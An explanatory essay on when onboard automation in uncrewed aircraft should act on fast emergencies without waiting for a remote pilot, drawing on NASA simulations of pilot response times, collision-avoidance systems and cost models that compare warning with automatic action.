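# Giving onboard automation authority over flight emergencies too fast for a remote pilot

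## Remote pilots, onboard automation and emergencies measured in seconds

A remote pilot on the ground flies an uncrewed aircraft, or drone, over a radio link and is responsible for the flight. Many problems, such as a low battery, worsening weather or an airport closure, develop slowly enough for the pilot to handle over the link. Others develop much faster. When another aircraft converges from the side, or the ground rises ahead of a descending drone, the last moment for a useful manoeuvre can pass before anyone on the ground has noticed the danger and sent a command. One answer is to let equipment on the aircraft act in such cases without waiting for the remote pilot.

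### Flying an aircraft from the ground

Drones range from insect-sized vehicles to the Global Hawk, a 6,700 kg jet. Each aircraft is part of a system that also includes a control station and the radio links between them. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, the human-factors researcher Hobbs compares the control stations of the more sophisticated types to industrial control rooms or offices. Their pilots sit in front of monitors and use keyboards, pull-down menus and a pointing device.

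A remote pilot learns nearly everything about the aircraft from screens, and cannot hear the engine, feel turbulence or smell a fire. One remote pilot told Hobbs's research team about an aircraft that kept climbing because its throttle was stuck. Someone in the cockpit would have felt the climb, but the remote pilot found out only when the display showed the aircraft 300 feet past the altitude where it should have levelled off.

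The radio link also adds delay. A command sent through a nearby ground antenna takes about a tenth of a second to reach the aircraft, and the reply takes about as long. The round trip by satellite can take a second or more. Steering by hand with that delay is hard, and an aircraft that needed constant steering would crash if the link broke. Nearly all drones of this kind therefore have automation that controls the aircraft from moment to moment, while the pilot gives it headings, altitudes and routes.

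Sometimes the link fails altogether, which is known in aviation as a lost link. The aircraft first keeps following the last command it received, since many interruptions last only milliseconds. If the link is still down when an onboard timer expires, after a few seconds near an airport and perhaps much longer elsewhere, the aircraft begins a procedure that the pilot chose in advance, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a set position. The pilot regains control when the link returns. The procedure can become dangerous if the crew doesn't keep it up to date. Hobbs describes a flight on which the crew had not updated it, so a lost link would have sent the aircraft through terrain on its way to the next waypoint. The next crew caught the error at the handover.

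So even an ordinary drone will sometimes fly without anyone in command of it from moment to moment. A lost-link procedure still carries out a human plan, but it protects poorly against dangers its planners did not foresee.

### From danger to manoeuvre

When the remote pilot has a working link, a response to danger takes eight steps. A sensor detects the danger, the downlink carries the data to the ground, and a display shows it. The pilot notices it, decides what to do and enters a command. The uplink then carries the command to the aircraft, and the aircraft manoeuvres.

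In a NASA simulation that Monk, Rorie and colleagues describe in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, fifteen active-duty drone pilots flew simulated aircraft of the MQ-9 Reaper type through busy Californian airspace. The simulated sensors could detect another aircraft at 15 nautical miles if it was broadcasting its position, but at only 8 by radar alone. A yellow alert meant that the pilot on the ground had to change course but had time to talk to air traffic control first, while a red alert meant moving at once. Coloured bands marked the headings and altitudes to avoid. The pilot chose a safe heading or altitude, set it by dragging a marker or typing a number, and clicked a button to send it.

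A faster radio link would have saved the pilots little time. With a single aircraft to look after, they took about 12 seconds on average from alert to command, and most of that went on noticing the alert, deciding what to do and entering the command. Pilots are worse at noticing when hours pass with nothing to do, and Hobbs cites research that found high levels of boredom and chronic fatigue among the pilots of Predator drones. They respond faster when the display recommends a single manoeuvre than when it offers a range of options or only shows the traffic. Entering the command can be clumsy. On one NASA drone, a routine request from air traffic control to highlight the aircraft on radar took seven steps with a trackball, where a cockpit pilot needs one. Another drone pilot, hurrying to lower the landing gear, pressed the button next to the correct one and shut down the engine.

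Once the pilot's command reaches the aircraft, the aircraft has to move, and the pilot has to wait for the downlink to see whether it did. An onboard system that acts by itself needs only the sensor, a computation and the manoeuvre. It avoids the delays from sending data to the pilot, displaying it, waiting for the pilot to respond and sending a command back.

### One supervisor for several aircraft

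In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set out requirements for drones joining ordinary civil airspace. Each would need a pilot, no pilot would control more than one at a time, and the FAA would not permit autonomous operations. Regulators have since let one pilot oversee many small delivery drones. Raju (2026), in *Wing Drone Delivery*, lists approvals that let one pilot at Wing, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, oversee 32 or 100 aircraft in the United States, depending on the rules for the flight, and 50 in Australia. Zipline (2026), another delivery company, lists an approval for 100.

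Makers of larger aircraft have started more modestly. Wisk (2026), a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi, announced in July that it had completed a simulation with NASA in which one person on the ground oversaw three aircraft. Wisk measured response times but did not include them in the announcement. NASA is interested because of growing demand for air cargo, operating costs and the limited supply of pilots, according to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*.

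A person who watches one or more largely automated aircraft and steps in only when needed is more a supervisor than a pilot. The FAA's proposed rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, Part 108, partly reflects this. Larger or riskier operators would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for compliance and staff readiness, and a flight coordinator, who oversees individual flights and so is closer to a supervisor in the ordinary sense. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline for issuing it.

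A pilot responsible for several aircraft has to find the right one before responding to an emergency. In the NASA simulation, the traffic display showed alerts from the viewpoint of one aircraft at a time. A pilot who heard an alarm for a different aircraft had to click on that one before seeing the threat properly or steering away from it. With a single threat, this added two or three seconds, which was not a statistically significant difference. With threats to two aircraft at once, pilots usually finished with one before starting on the other, and the second aircraft waited about 30 seconds for its command. Some pilots did not know about the second threat until its alarm escalated.

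The delay therefore depends less on how many aircraft a person watches than on how many need attention at once. The pilots still kept the required distance in 99% of the planned conflicts, but the alerts in that simulation were meant to keep aircraft comfortably apart and came earlier than an alert to an imminent collision would.

There is evidence that supervising many drones need not overload a pilot. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested Wing's pilots on Wing's own delivery simulator and found no significant difference in overall workload between roughly 25–30 drones in the air and 80–100. They concluded that the result debunks the theory that more aircraft mean worse performance. That seems too strong, because they measured workload, attention and awareness, and did not test how fast a pilot could rescue a drone in trouble. They also note that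 Wing's drones respond to unexpected events without human help. One person may well be able to watch a hundred such aircraft because the automation already handles the urgent tasks.

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) let one Wing pilot fly up to 50 small drones at once in areas closed to outsiders. It required the pilot to configure the ground station for automatic emergency actions, such as returning home, descending or holding position.

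### Systems that warn, advise and act

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) keeps combat aircraft from flying into the ground. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not pull up, the computer takes control and flies the recovery.

Emergency autoland is for small passenger aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly, for instance after a heart attack. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it activates itself when it detects that the pilot has stopped responding. It then selects an airport, flies there and lands.

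ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for larger uncrewed aircraft. It tracks nearby traffic and, when there is a risk of collision, selects a climb, descent or turn. Hobbs expects that drones with ACAS Xu will need to be able to perform the manoeuvre without the pilot, because the link may be down and the response has to be quick.

Auto-GCAS and autoland both come from aircraft with people on board. A fighter pilot feels the aircraft roll and can take the controls without relying on a radio link. Their record is therefore good evidence of what automation can do in an emergency, but weaker evidence of how a remote pilot would work with it.

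Older safety systems stop short of taking control. As Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry, first issues a traffic alert. This warns the crew that another aircraft is near and helps them to spot it, but the crew decide how to respond. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to make a specific manoeuvre at once, such as a climb. The pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre, and the TCAS calculations allow them five seconds to begin.

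A warning may not save an aircraft even when the pilots respond immediately. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, when its ground proximity warning sounded. The pilots began to climb at once but forgot to retract the speed brakes, wing panels they had raised to help the aircraft descend, and it crashed. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically could have prevented the accident, since it is hard to imagine why a pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together.

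The technical step from advising a manoeuvre to carrying it out can be small. *Automated Collision Avoidance (ACA) and Automated Return to Course (ARTC)* (Scheff, 2018) uses an industry committee's definition of automated collision avoidance, in which the system reacts to a resolution advisory without input from the pilot. The automation receives the advisory, alerts the remote pilot, leaves time to intervene where that is appropriate, and sends the manoeuvre to the flight controls. The pilot can watch the manoeuvre and gets a message when it ends. The advisory may be the same one an airline crew would hear through a loudspeaker.

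Sending TCAS advisories directly to the flight controls is a major change for safety. TCAS sometimes issues unnecessary advisories, and a crew that is certain an advisory is unnecessary may disregard it. With a direct connection, an unnecessary advisory moves the aircraft unless someone stops it in time.

### The rule of final authority

Authority here means the power to start, shape or stop an action of the aircraft without anyone else's permission. The traditional rule is that the human must have the final say. Inagaki calls this rule the principle of human-centred automation and traces it to Billings and Woods, who studied how people work with automation.

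A ten-level scale by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank helps show where a design breaks the rule. At level 4 the computer suggests one action. At level 5 it carries out that action if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the human. Inagaki draws the line between levels 5 and 6, because from level 6 upwards the computer can act without the human's approval. TCAS, at level 4, complies with the rule. Inagaki puts an early version of Auto-GCAS at level 6, because it first warned the pilot to pull up and took over only if the pilot did not respond.

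Auto-GCAS is a protective function, an onboard system that stays passive until it detects a specific danger and then takes control to avert it. Autoland is also one when it starts by itself, as is ACAS Xu when its advisories go straight to the flight controls. Each makes an exception to the rule for a narrow class of dangers, because a human may be unable to respond in time or at all. A design can let the machine start a manoeuvre without permission and still let a human stop it, or switch the function off before the flight. For a remote pilot, though, the power to stop the manoeuvre is useful only if the link is up and the manoeuvre lasts longer than the pilot takes to respond.

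That leaves open when it is justified to give a machine this authority over an emergency, and what remains for the human to do once the machine handles the fastest and most dangerous ones.

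## What makes a contingency time-critical

A contingency is an event in flight that the normal plan does not cover and that needs a response. It is time-critical when the time left to act is shorter than the time the responsible human reliably needs. A fast emergency is therefore not time-critical if the remote pilot can reliably respond in time.

Available time runs from the first usable sign of danger to the last moment an effective manoeuvre can begin. Response time runs from that same sign until the aircraft begins to manoeuvre, so it includes the radio link's delay as well as the pilot's.

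### Why the average is the wrong yardstick

Pilots who respond in 3 seconds on average can still miss a 5-second deadline. One who is reading a message on another screen might take 11 seconds. Response times can't fall much below a second but have no upper limit, so a good average can include a few very slow responses.

The useful quantity is how often the response time R exceeds the available time A. A contingency is time-critical for a given pilot and aircraft if

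P(R > A) > p

where p is the largest share of late responses that is acceptable. Research on pilots cannot supply p. A regulator or operator has to choose it, and should choose a much smaller number for a mid-air collision than for an abandoned delivery. If 97 responses in 100 come in time, the contingency is time-critical at a p of 1% and not at a p of 5%.

*The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) describes a simulated remote pilot whose response delay can come from a skewed distribution with a long tail of slow responses. The model draws one delay for all the collision advisories in an encounter, so a pilot who responds slowly to the first also responds slowly to the rest. If real pilots behave this way, late responses cluster within encounters.

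### How earlier detection slows an emergency down

The ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems, which includes ACAS Xu, can warn of the same aircraft twice. *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2023) reports that the yellow alert comes about 90 seconds before closest approach and the resolution advisory (RA) about 30 seconds before. A remote pilot who gets only the RA has about a minute less to respond.

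How much warning the pilot gets depends on the sensor's range. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 160 and 140 knots close at five nautical miles a minute, so a sensor that reaches 20 nautical miles gives four minutes' warning, and one that reaches 6.7 gives about 80 seconds. *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) describes a NASA simulation that used the longer range for aircraft that broadcast their position and the shorter one for aircraft that only the drone's radar could detect.

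When only radar detected the other aircraft, the yellow alert lasted 16 seconds on average before a resolution advisory (RA) replaced it. Pilots with more notice took about 18 seconds to respond to a yellow alert, partly because they had to talk to a controller first. In 37 of 65 radar-only encounters, the RA came before the pilot had manoeuvred. An earlier NASA simulation gave the radar a range of 8 miles, 1.3 miles more than in this test, which would add about 16 seconds of warning at the same closing speed. Rorie, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu*, also attribute the more frequent losses of safe separation from radar-only aircraft to the radar's limited range. The test was hard because its scripted yellow-alert encounter with a radar-only aircraft was always a fast head-on approach.

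Whether a contingency such as a converging aircraft is time-critical depends on the event, the range at which it is detected, and who has to respond. A better radar can detect the aircraft early enough that it is no longer time-critical, even if no one responds faster.

### How fast pilots answer an advisory

ACAS Xu's logic expects a response to a first resolution advisory within 5 seconds and to a follow-up within 2.5. Rorie, Sadler and colleagues (2019), in *ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results*, tested whether pilots could respond that quickly from a drone control station. The five pilots in the response-time tests all came from crewed aircraft and had TCAS experience. The advisories were scripted, and the pilots had no other traffic, no controller to talk to and no other tasks.

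On average the pilots took 4.5 seconds to send a climb or descent, 7.4 seconds to send a turn, and 9.1 seconds when the advisory called for both. Only the vertical average met the 5-second requirement. In some encounters a second advisory came 8 seconds after the first, for example to add a turn to a climb. The pilots were no quicker the second time, taking 5.2 seconds for a vertical follow-up and 7.5 for a horizontal one when they were allowed 2.5.

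The pilots complied with practically every advisory, so reluctance does not explain the delay. Neither a text box spelling out the advisory nor a reworded spoken alert made them faster. The type of manoeuvre affected the delay most, and vertical manoeuvres were simpler to enter at the control station.

NASA then changed the control station so that, in a June 2019 simulation, it filled in the recommended heading or vertical speed automatically and the pilot only had to click "Send". Sixteen active-duty drone pilots used it while dealing with controllers, other traffic, chat messages and scripted equipment failures. Monk and colleagues report that pilots took an average of 2.9 seconds to respond to first resolution advisories (RAs), with 97% of responses under 5 seconds. For follow-up RAs, 70% of responses met the 2.5-second requirement, but slower ones raised the average to 2.7 seconds. Stroeve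 and colleagues, describing the same experiment, report an overall mean of about 2.8 seconds, with responses ranging from under one second to more than ten.

Some of that improvement may come from the change of pilots, since the sixteen flew drones for a living and the five did not. But most of the advisories in the later simulation were turns, which had taken over 7 seconds before, so the automatic entry probably accounts for most of it. Automatic entry also changed the pilot's job to approving manoeuvres that the computer proposed, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The pilots still used some judgement. They ignored about half of the later changes of heading, often because they were already turning that way. Ignored advisories have no response time, so the averages cover only the advisories that pilots responded to.

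Five pilots are too few to show how slow the slowest responses can be. Each pilot saw each simple type of advisory eight times, giving 40 responses per type. If one response in a hundred were dangerously slow, a set of 40 would include none that slow about two-thirds of the time, even if the responses were independent.

Smith and colleagues had twelve helicopter pilots fly a simulated air taxi with a control stick and measured an average response time of 2.05 seconds, compared with less than one second for an automatic response. There were no near-collisions with either. The researchers caution that the pilots' times are probably the fastest one can reasonably expect, because the airspace was simple and the advisories came in quick succession. The pilots also knew what was coming, whereas in ordinary flying an advisory comes after hours of uneventful flight.

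Such studies therefore measure something close to a best case, which makes a failure more informative than a success. If undistracted pilots who are waiting for an advisory miss the 5-second mark, a distracted pilot with the same controls will hardly do better, and a study of five people is enough to raise that concern. A supervisor six hours into a quiet shift may miss the mark even if the pilots in the study meet it.

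### A climb with 12 seconds to spare

In an example with round numbers, a drone receives a resolution advisory (RA) to climb when closest approach is 30 seconds away. The drone climbs at 1,000 feet per minute, the rate ACAS Xu's first vertical advisories typically call for, and the other aircraft stays level at the drone's original altitude. If 300 feet of height is enough to be safe, the climb takes 18 seconds, so the drone has to begin within 12 seconds of the advisory.

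| Time from advisory to start of climb | Seconds to spare | Height gained by closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s (onboard automation) | 11 | 483 ft |
| 5 s | 7 | 417 ft |
| 9 s | 3 | 350 ft |
| 11.5 s (9 s plus link and display delay) | 0.5 | 308 ft |
| 12.5 s (10 s plus link and display delay) | −0.5 | 292 ft |

Responses of 5 and 9 seconds are both fast enough, and the slower one loses about 67 feet of climb. But the NASA figures only cover the time until the pilot sends the command. Stroeve and colleagues cite standards that allow up to a second for the downlink, a second for the uplink and half a second for the traffic display. These delays leave the 9-second response with half a second to spare. The aircraft also needs time to reach its full climb rate. At the gentle acceleration the standards assume for a first advisory, this adds about one more second, which makes the 9-second response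 too late.

The 12-second figure assumes that the drone must gain 300 feet. A near mid-air collision is officially defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Gaining only 100 feet would take 6 seconds and leave 24 to respond, but with almost no allowance for errors in measuring altitude or a course change by the other aircraft. A drone that climbs at only 500 feet per minute needs 36 seconds to gain 300 feet, so even an instant response would be too late, and the drone would need a different manoeuvre or an earlier warning.

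### Too slow, or unable to act

Arguments for onboard authority often conflate two reasons for it. A human may be too slow, as in the example above, or may be unable to act because the link is down or a pilot on board is unconscious. When the human cannot act, the amount of time available hardly matters. If a drone loses its link with half an hour of battery left, no one on the ground can use that time to control it.

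Writing q for the chance that the human cannot act, the total chance of a missed response is

q + (1 − q) × P(R > A)

where R now covers only the humans who can respond. Suppose that q is 1% and that 3% of the remaining responses come too late. The total is about 4%. Halving the late responses with a better display brings it down to about 2.5%, but no display, alarm or training can bring it below 1%. Only a second link, a second person or onboard automation can do that.

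Estimating q from ordinary flying would be a mistake, because emergencies and lost links can share a cause. An electrical fault may disable both an engine and the radio. A drone that descends too low behind a hill may lose its line of sight to the ground antenna just when it is in danger of hitting the ground.

Automation also needs a different kind of authority when the pilot is too slow than when the pilot is unconscious. A slow pilot needs help for a few seconds and can then take the aircraft back, as after an Auto-GCAS recovery. That pilot may also have information the automation lacks, so it is useful for them to be able to stop the manoeuvre. When the pilot is unconscious, emergency autoland has to fly the rest of the flight with nobody at the controls to override it. The hard part is establishing that the pilot really cannot respond. Evidence that remote pilots take 9 seconds to enter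 a turn therefore supports automating the turn, but not letting a machine choose an airport.

A lost link can make an emergency too fast for a remote pilot, depending on how long the link is down. An interruption of a few milliseconds adds a little delay, but one of 20 seconds would keep the pilot from acting at any point in the 12-second climb example.

### Cases that strain the definition

The right response to an engine failure during takeoff can change within seconds. Multi-engine airliners have a decision speed, by which the crew must begin stopping if they are to stop on the remaining runway. If an aircraft gaining 4 knots a second loses an engine 8 knots below that speed, the crew has two seconds to begin stopping. The delay on a satellite link could take up a second or more of that. Above decision speed, the right response is normally to continue the takeoff, which is still possible.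 Available time therefore has to be defined for a particular manoeuvre, and losing one option is not always catastrophic. A short deadline also does not determine who should decide. One mathematical model of the takeoff decision assigns it sometimes to the pilot and sometimes to the machine.

Cabin depressurisation at high altitude can quickly incapacitate a pilot on board. At 35,000 feet, a pilot without an oxygen mask has perhaps 30 to 60 seconds of clear thinking. A pilot who puts the mask on in that time can fly a normal emergency descent, but one who doesn't will soon be unable to act. A remote pilot has a rare advantage here, because they breathe normal air throughout and a link delay of a second or so matters little. The same event may therefore be time-critical for a crew on board but not for a pilot on the ground.

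Batteries usually run down slowly, but the warning can come very late. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) examined several crashes of the DJI Matrice 210, a commercial drone, in 2018. In the September accident, AAIB (2019) found that the drone detected low voltage nine seconds before the flight ended, while the batteries still indicated 77% charge. It switched to automatic landing three seconds later, and the motors stopped at a height of 20 metres. The AAIB also reported that in a July crash in Scotland, power failed at 25 metres, 17 seconds after the drone detected low voltage. Another Matrice suddenly fell while hovering over central Manchester, when the controller still showed more than 12 minutes of flight time.

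The charge reading was wrong, so the first usable sign came almost at the end. In the September and July accidents, onboard automation responded faster than most remote pilots could have, and the drones still crashed. By then there was probably no time left for a pilot or the automation to prevent a crash. An accurate battery gauge would have helped more than giving the automation more authority.

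People can also miss a slow battery problem even when the gauge is accurate. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones over a wildfire. In one scenario, one drone's battery began draining unusually fast. Only two of the ten pilots responded, after about 78 seconds on average, and most of the others never noticed. When a software assistant reported the rising risk and recommended an action, all ten responded.

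It is fairer to apply the definition after giving the pilot the best alert and the quickest controls that are practical. Otherwise, a designer can mistake a poor display for a limit of human speed. Taken literally, the definition makes the unassisted battery drain time-critical, because most of the pilots would have needed unlimited time to respond. But every pilot responded when given a message, so the label would be misleading. NASA's "Send" button supports the same approach for collision advisories.

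A second emergency during the first can make an otherwise manageable event time-critical, because the second has to wait for the pilot's attention. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, modelled one remote pilot who makes the radio calls for several air taxis. They took the length of the calls, about 14 seconds on average, from an earlier experiment with human pilots. The average wait before the pilot can start on a new call is

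wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the length of a call and ρ is the share of time the pilot is busy. With four aircraft the pilot is busy 28% of the time and a call waits 5.8 seconds. With twelve aircraft the pilot is busy 80% of the time and the wait is 56 seconds. Three times the aircraft produce almost ten times the delay.

The model handles these routine calls strictly in order, but a real pilot would presumably drop one to deal with a red alert, so the 56 seconds is not an estimate of the delay in an emergency. The model also assumes that the pilot switches between calls instantly, which makes its waits too short. Two simultaneous red alerts are harder, because the pilot cannot safely postpone either one. In tests with less urgent alerts, NASA measured a 30-second wait for the second of two threatened drones, more than twice the 12 seconds available in the climb example. A failure of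 the automation during an automatic avoidance manoeuvre is also a second emergency, and pilots in another part of the 2019 NASA tests took 6.5 seconds just to notice such a failure.

A pilot can sometimes deal with several aircraft in trouble at once, though. In another scenario that Dulchinos and colleagues ran, bad weather closed in on all four drones, and the pilot could send them all home with a single command. Five of the ten pilots did so without the assistant, and all ten did with it. One command was enough because all four drones needed the same response. Two drones that each have to avoid a different aircraft need separate manoeuvres, so the pilot has to command them one after the other.

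## The argument for machine authority, premise by premise

The case for letting an onboard system act without permission has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In some emergencies the responsible human cannot respond in time.
2. The machine can detect those emergencies well enough.
3. The machine can tell that the human is not already responding.
4. The machine's errors cost less than the crashes it prevents.
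5. So in those emergencies the machine should act without asking.

Most of the formal work on this argument concerns car drivers and airline crews. The reasoning applies to remote pilots better than the numbers do. A driver may have only a few seconds after a collision warning, whereas TCAS issues its resolution advisories 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, according to Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*. A remote pilot who gets the same advisory has about as much time as an airline crew, minus the link delay.

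### Premise 1: the human cannot respond in time

Slow responses often come from poor design, and a better display takes less authority from the pilot than an automatic manoeuvre does. NASA's "Send" button made drone pilots much faster while leaving the decision with them. Similarly, when an engine fails on the runway during takeoff, a pilot who sees the message "Engine failure" must still work out whether to stop or continue. In an experiment, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999, *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*) found that a message reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better.

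But Inagaki reports that people with the improved display still decided less accurately than people and a computer that could pass the decision between them. A display also can't help a remote pilot whose link is down.

A more modest proposal is to let the pilot decide when to call in the automation. Rouse, an early researcher on automation that adapts to its user's workload, noted in 1988 that a person with enough attention to spare for instructing and monitoring an aid could probably do the task without it. The laboratory evidence that Inagaki reviews is mixed. In one experiment, people managed their tasks more efficiently if they chose when to use the automation. In others, leaving the choice to the computer seemed to work better when the workload jumped unexpectedly, and tired people often failed to switch the automation on when they should have. A supervisor who meets a sudden emergency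 late in a quiet shift faces both the jump in workload and the fatigue.

### Premise 2: the machine can detect the danger

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it goes off, because real danger is rare. Parasuraman and Hancock calculated this for car collision warnings in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), a volume of conference papers. Their hypothetical detector catches 99.23% of impending collisions and gives a false alarm in 0.5% of safe situations. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 situations produce about 99 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so one alarm in six is real. If one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, one alarm in 50 is real. Making the detector sensitive enough to catch 99.9% of impending collisions lowers that to one in 286.

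Frequent false alarms are a serious problem for a warning system, because people who hear many of them respond more slowly or stop responding. False alarms don't make an automatic system less responsive, but each one makes it maneuver the aircraft.

An automatic system can, however, wait longer before deciding. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, note that collecting more data and judging at the latest possible moment should reduce false detections. A late warning leaves a human too little time to respond, but a machine can still act, and automatic ground collision avoidance relies on this. Waiting helps when the doubt is about where another aircraft will go next, but not when a sensor steadily gives a wrong altitude.

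### Premise 3: the human is not already responding

In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, a car's computer first checks whether the situation is dangerous, for instance because the vehicle ahead is braking hard. If it is, the computer checks whether the driver is braking and applies the brakes only if the driver is not. The second check is easy because the car's electronics already register the brakes. Failing to detect the driver's braking is also fairly harmless, since the automatic braking adds to the driver's own and the car only slows harder than expected.

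Both problems are worse for a drone. The pilot may have sent a command that has not yet arrived, and until it does, the aircraft cannot distinguish a pilot who has responded from one who has not noticed the emergency. The pilot's and the automation's evasive manoeuvres may also cancel each other out, as when one commands a right turn and the other a left, or one a climb and the other a descent.

A pilot may also do something on purpose that looks dangerous, such as flying close to a bridge to inspect it. Inagaki and Sheridan analyze the equivalent for a car, in which a driver starts to change lanes as a faster vehicle comes up from behind. The computer can warn the driver, make the steering wheel harder to turn, or ignore the steering for a while. Ignoring the steering prevents the most accidents in their model, but drivers in simulator experiments by Inagaki and others did not fully accept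 it, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. They readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they failed to do, but resent it stopping them from doing what they want.

The argument is therefore strongest when the remote pilot has done nothing. A pilot who is deliberately steering close to an obstacle may have information the aircraft lacks, and premise 3 does not justify overruling that pilot.

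### Premise 4: the errors cost less than the crashes

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion for choosing between a human and a machine. It compares their expected costs, which depend on how often each misses a real failure, how often each raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. If right decisions cost nothing, the expected cost for either one is

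p × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × f × (cost of a false alarm)

where p is the chance that a situation is dangerous, m is the share of dangers missed and f is the share of safe situations that trigger a false alarm. The better choice is whichever has the lower total.

A lower miss rate alone does not show that automation is the better choice. Suppose that a remote pilot misses 4% of dangers and the automation misses 1%, but the pilot manoeuvres needlessly in one safe situation in 10,000 and the automation in one in 1,000. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless manoeuvre, the automation is the better choice until safe situations outnumber dangerous ones by about 33,000 to 1. Beyond that, its extra needless manoeuvres do more harm than the pilot's extra misses.

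In practice the choice is often between a machine that warns and a machine that acts. Inagaki and Sheridan compare the two for a human who has not responded to a real danger:

prevention by warning = d × n × w

prevention by action = d × n

Here d is the chance that the machine detects the danger, n the chance that it correctly detects the human's inaction, and w the chance that the human acts on the warning. The multiplication assumes that the two kinds of detection fail independently. With d and n at 0.99 and w at 0.7, a warning prevents 68.6% of crashes and automatic action prevents 98.0%. In 1,000 such emergencies, automatic action prevents 294 more crashes than a warning.

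Acting can never come out worse on this measure, because it removes a factor that is at most 1. The cost is in the safe situations, where the machine acts falsely with probability f × n. Inagaki and Sheridan describe that cost without putting a price on it, but a price is easy to add. If a crash costs K times as much as a false action, acting and warning break even when the number of safe situations for each dangerous one is

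d × (1 − w) × K / f

The factor n drops out because it multiplies both the benefit and the harm. With a false detection in one safe situation in 1,000 and a crash 1,000 times as harmful as a false action, the result is 0.99 × 0.3 × 1,000 / 0.001, or 297,000. The calculation leaves out the harm done by false warnings, which includes teaching people to ignore warnings. Counting it would favour acting still more.

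| Change to the example | Prevented by warning | Prevented by action | Safe situations per dangerous one at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 98.0% | 297,000 |
| Human acts on 96% of warnings | 94.1% | 98.0% | 39,600 |
| Human cannot act on any warning | 0% | 98.0% | 990,000 |
| Machine detects 90% of dangers | 62.4% | 89.1% | 270,000 |
| Machine recognises inaction 90% of the time | 62.4% | 89.1% | 297,000 |
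| False detection in 1 safe situation in 100 | 68.6% | 98.0% | 29,700 |
| A crash costs 100 times a false action | 68.6% | 98.0% | 29,700 |

A somewhat weaker detector hardly changes the choice between warning and acting, although it leads to more crashes either way. The false detection rate and the relative severity of a crash matter far more, because estimates of either can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A reliable human supervisor considerably weakens the case for automatic action. Losing the link to the aircraft strengthens it, but also leaves the supervisor unable to stop a false action.

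The figure of 297,000 also depends on what counts as a situation. It is large if a situation is a whole flight. But if the machine makes a new judgement every second, 297,000 situations take only 82 hours, and a false detection rate of one in 1,000 would mean a needless manoeuvre about every 17 minutes. Such a system would need a far lower rate.

Counting activations avoids the problem. Acting beats warning as long as there are fewer than (1 − w) × K false activations for each genuine one. That limit is 300 in the example, and 40 if the human acts on 96% of warnings. Parasuraman and Hancock's detector, at one real alarm in 50, gives 49 false alarms for each real one, so acting would beat warning under the first limit but not the second.

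K is the hardest number to defend. Setting it at 1,000 treats a crash as 1,000 times as bad as a false action. If false actions do no harm except by causing crashes, this assumes that one in a thousand causes a crash. That may be cautious for a short climb in empty sky but reckless for a sudden descent near the ground or other traffic. K also depends on what the aircraft might hit. If a small drone crashes in a field, its owner loses some money, so preventing that crash justifies much less risk to other people than preventing a collision with an airliner.

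The model also assumes that the automatic action works once it begins. Even a perfect detector doesn't help if the drone is too slow to get out of the way.

In Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, Inagaki describes an experiment that tests the trade-off with people instead of assumed probabilities. Thirty computer science students ran a simulated heating plant in which pipes leaked or broke. The warnings were right 100%, 90% or 70% of the time and, when wrong, could mistake a leak for a break. There were far fewer accidents when the computer could send a repair crew or shut down the plant by itself than when only the student could. In severe faults, the plant also lost less fluid under the computer's control, however reliable the warnings were. The students did better on small faults with reliable warnings, and they were needed to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. These results fit the formulas, although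 students running a heating plant differ greatly from remote pilots.

The formulas also leave out how automation affects the person using it. In the same volume, Desmond, Hancock and Monette report that 40 drivers in a simulator steered less accurately after an automatic driving system failed than after a wind gust that pushed the car off course by the same amount. The difference lasted about 20 seconds. A second study of 11 drivers, who kept their hands on the wheel, gave the same result. A system that takes over for a few seconds and otherwise leaves the person driving should impair their performance less. But remote pilots already rely on automation to keep the aircraft flying, so a protective function adds to automation that may have dulled their responses.

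### The principle of the human's final say

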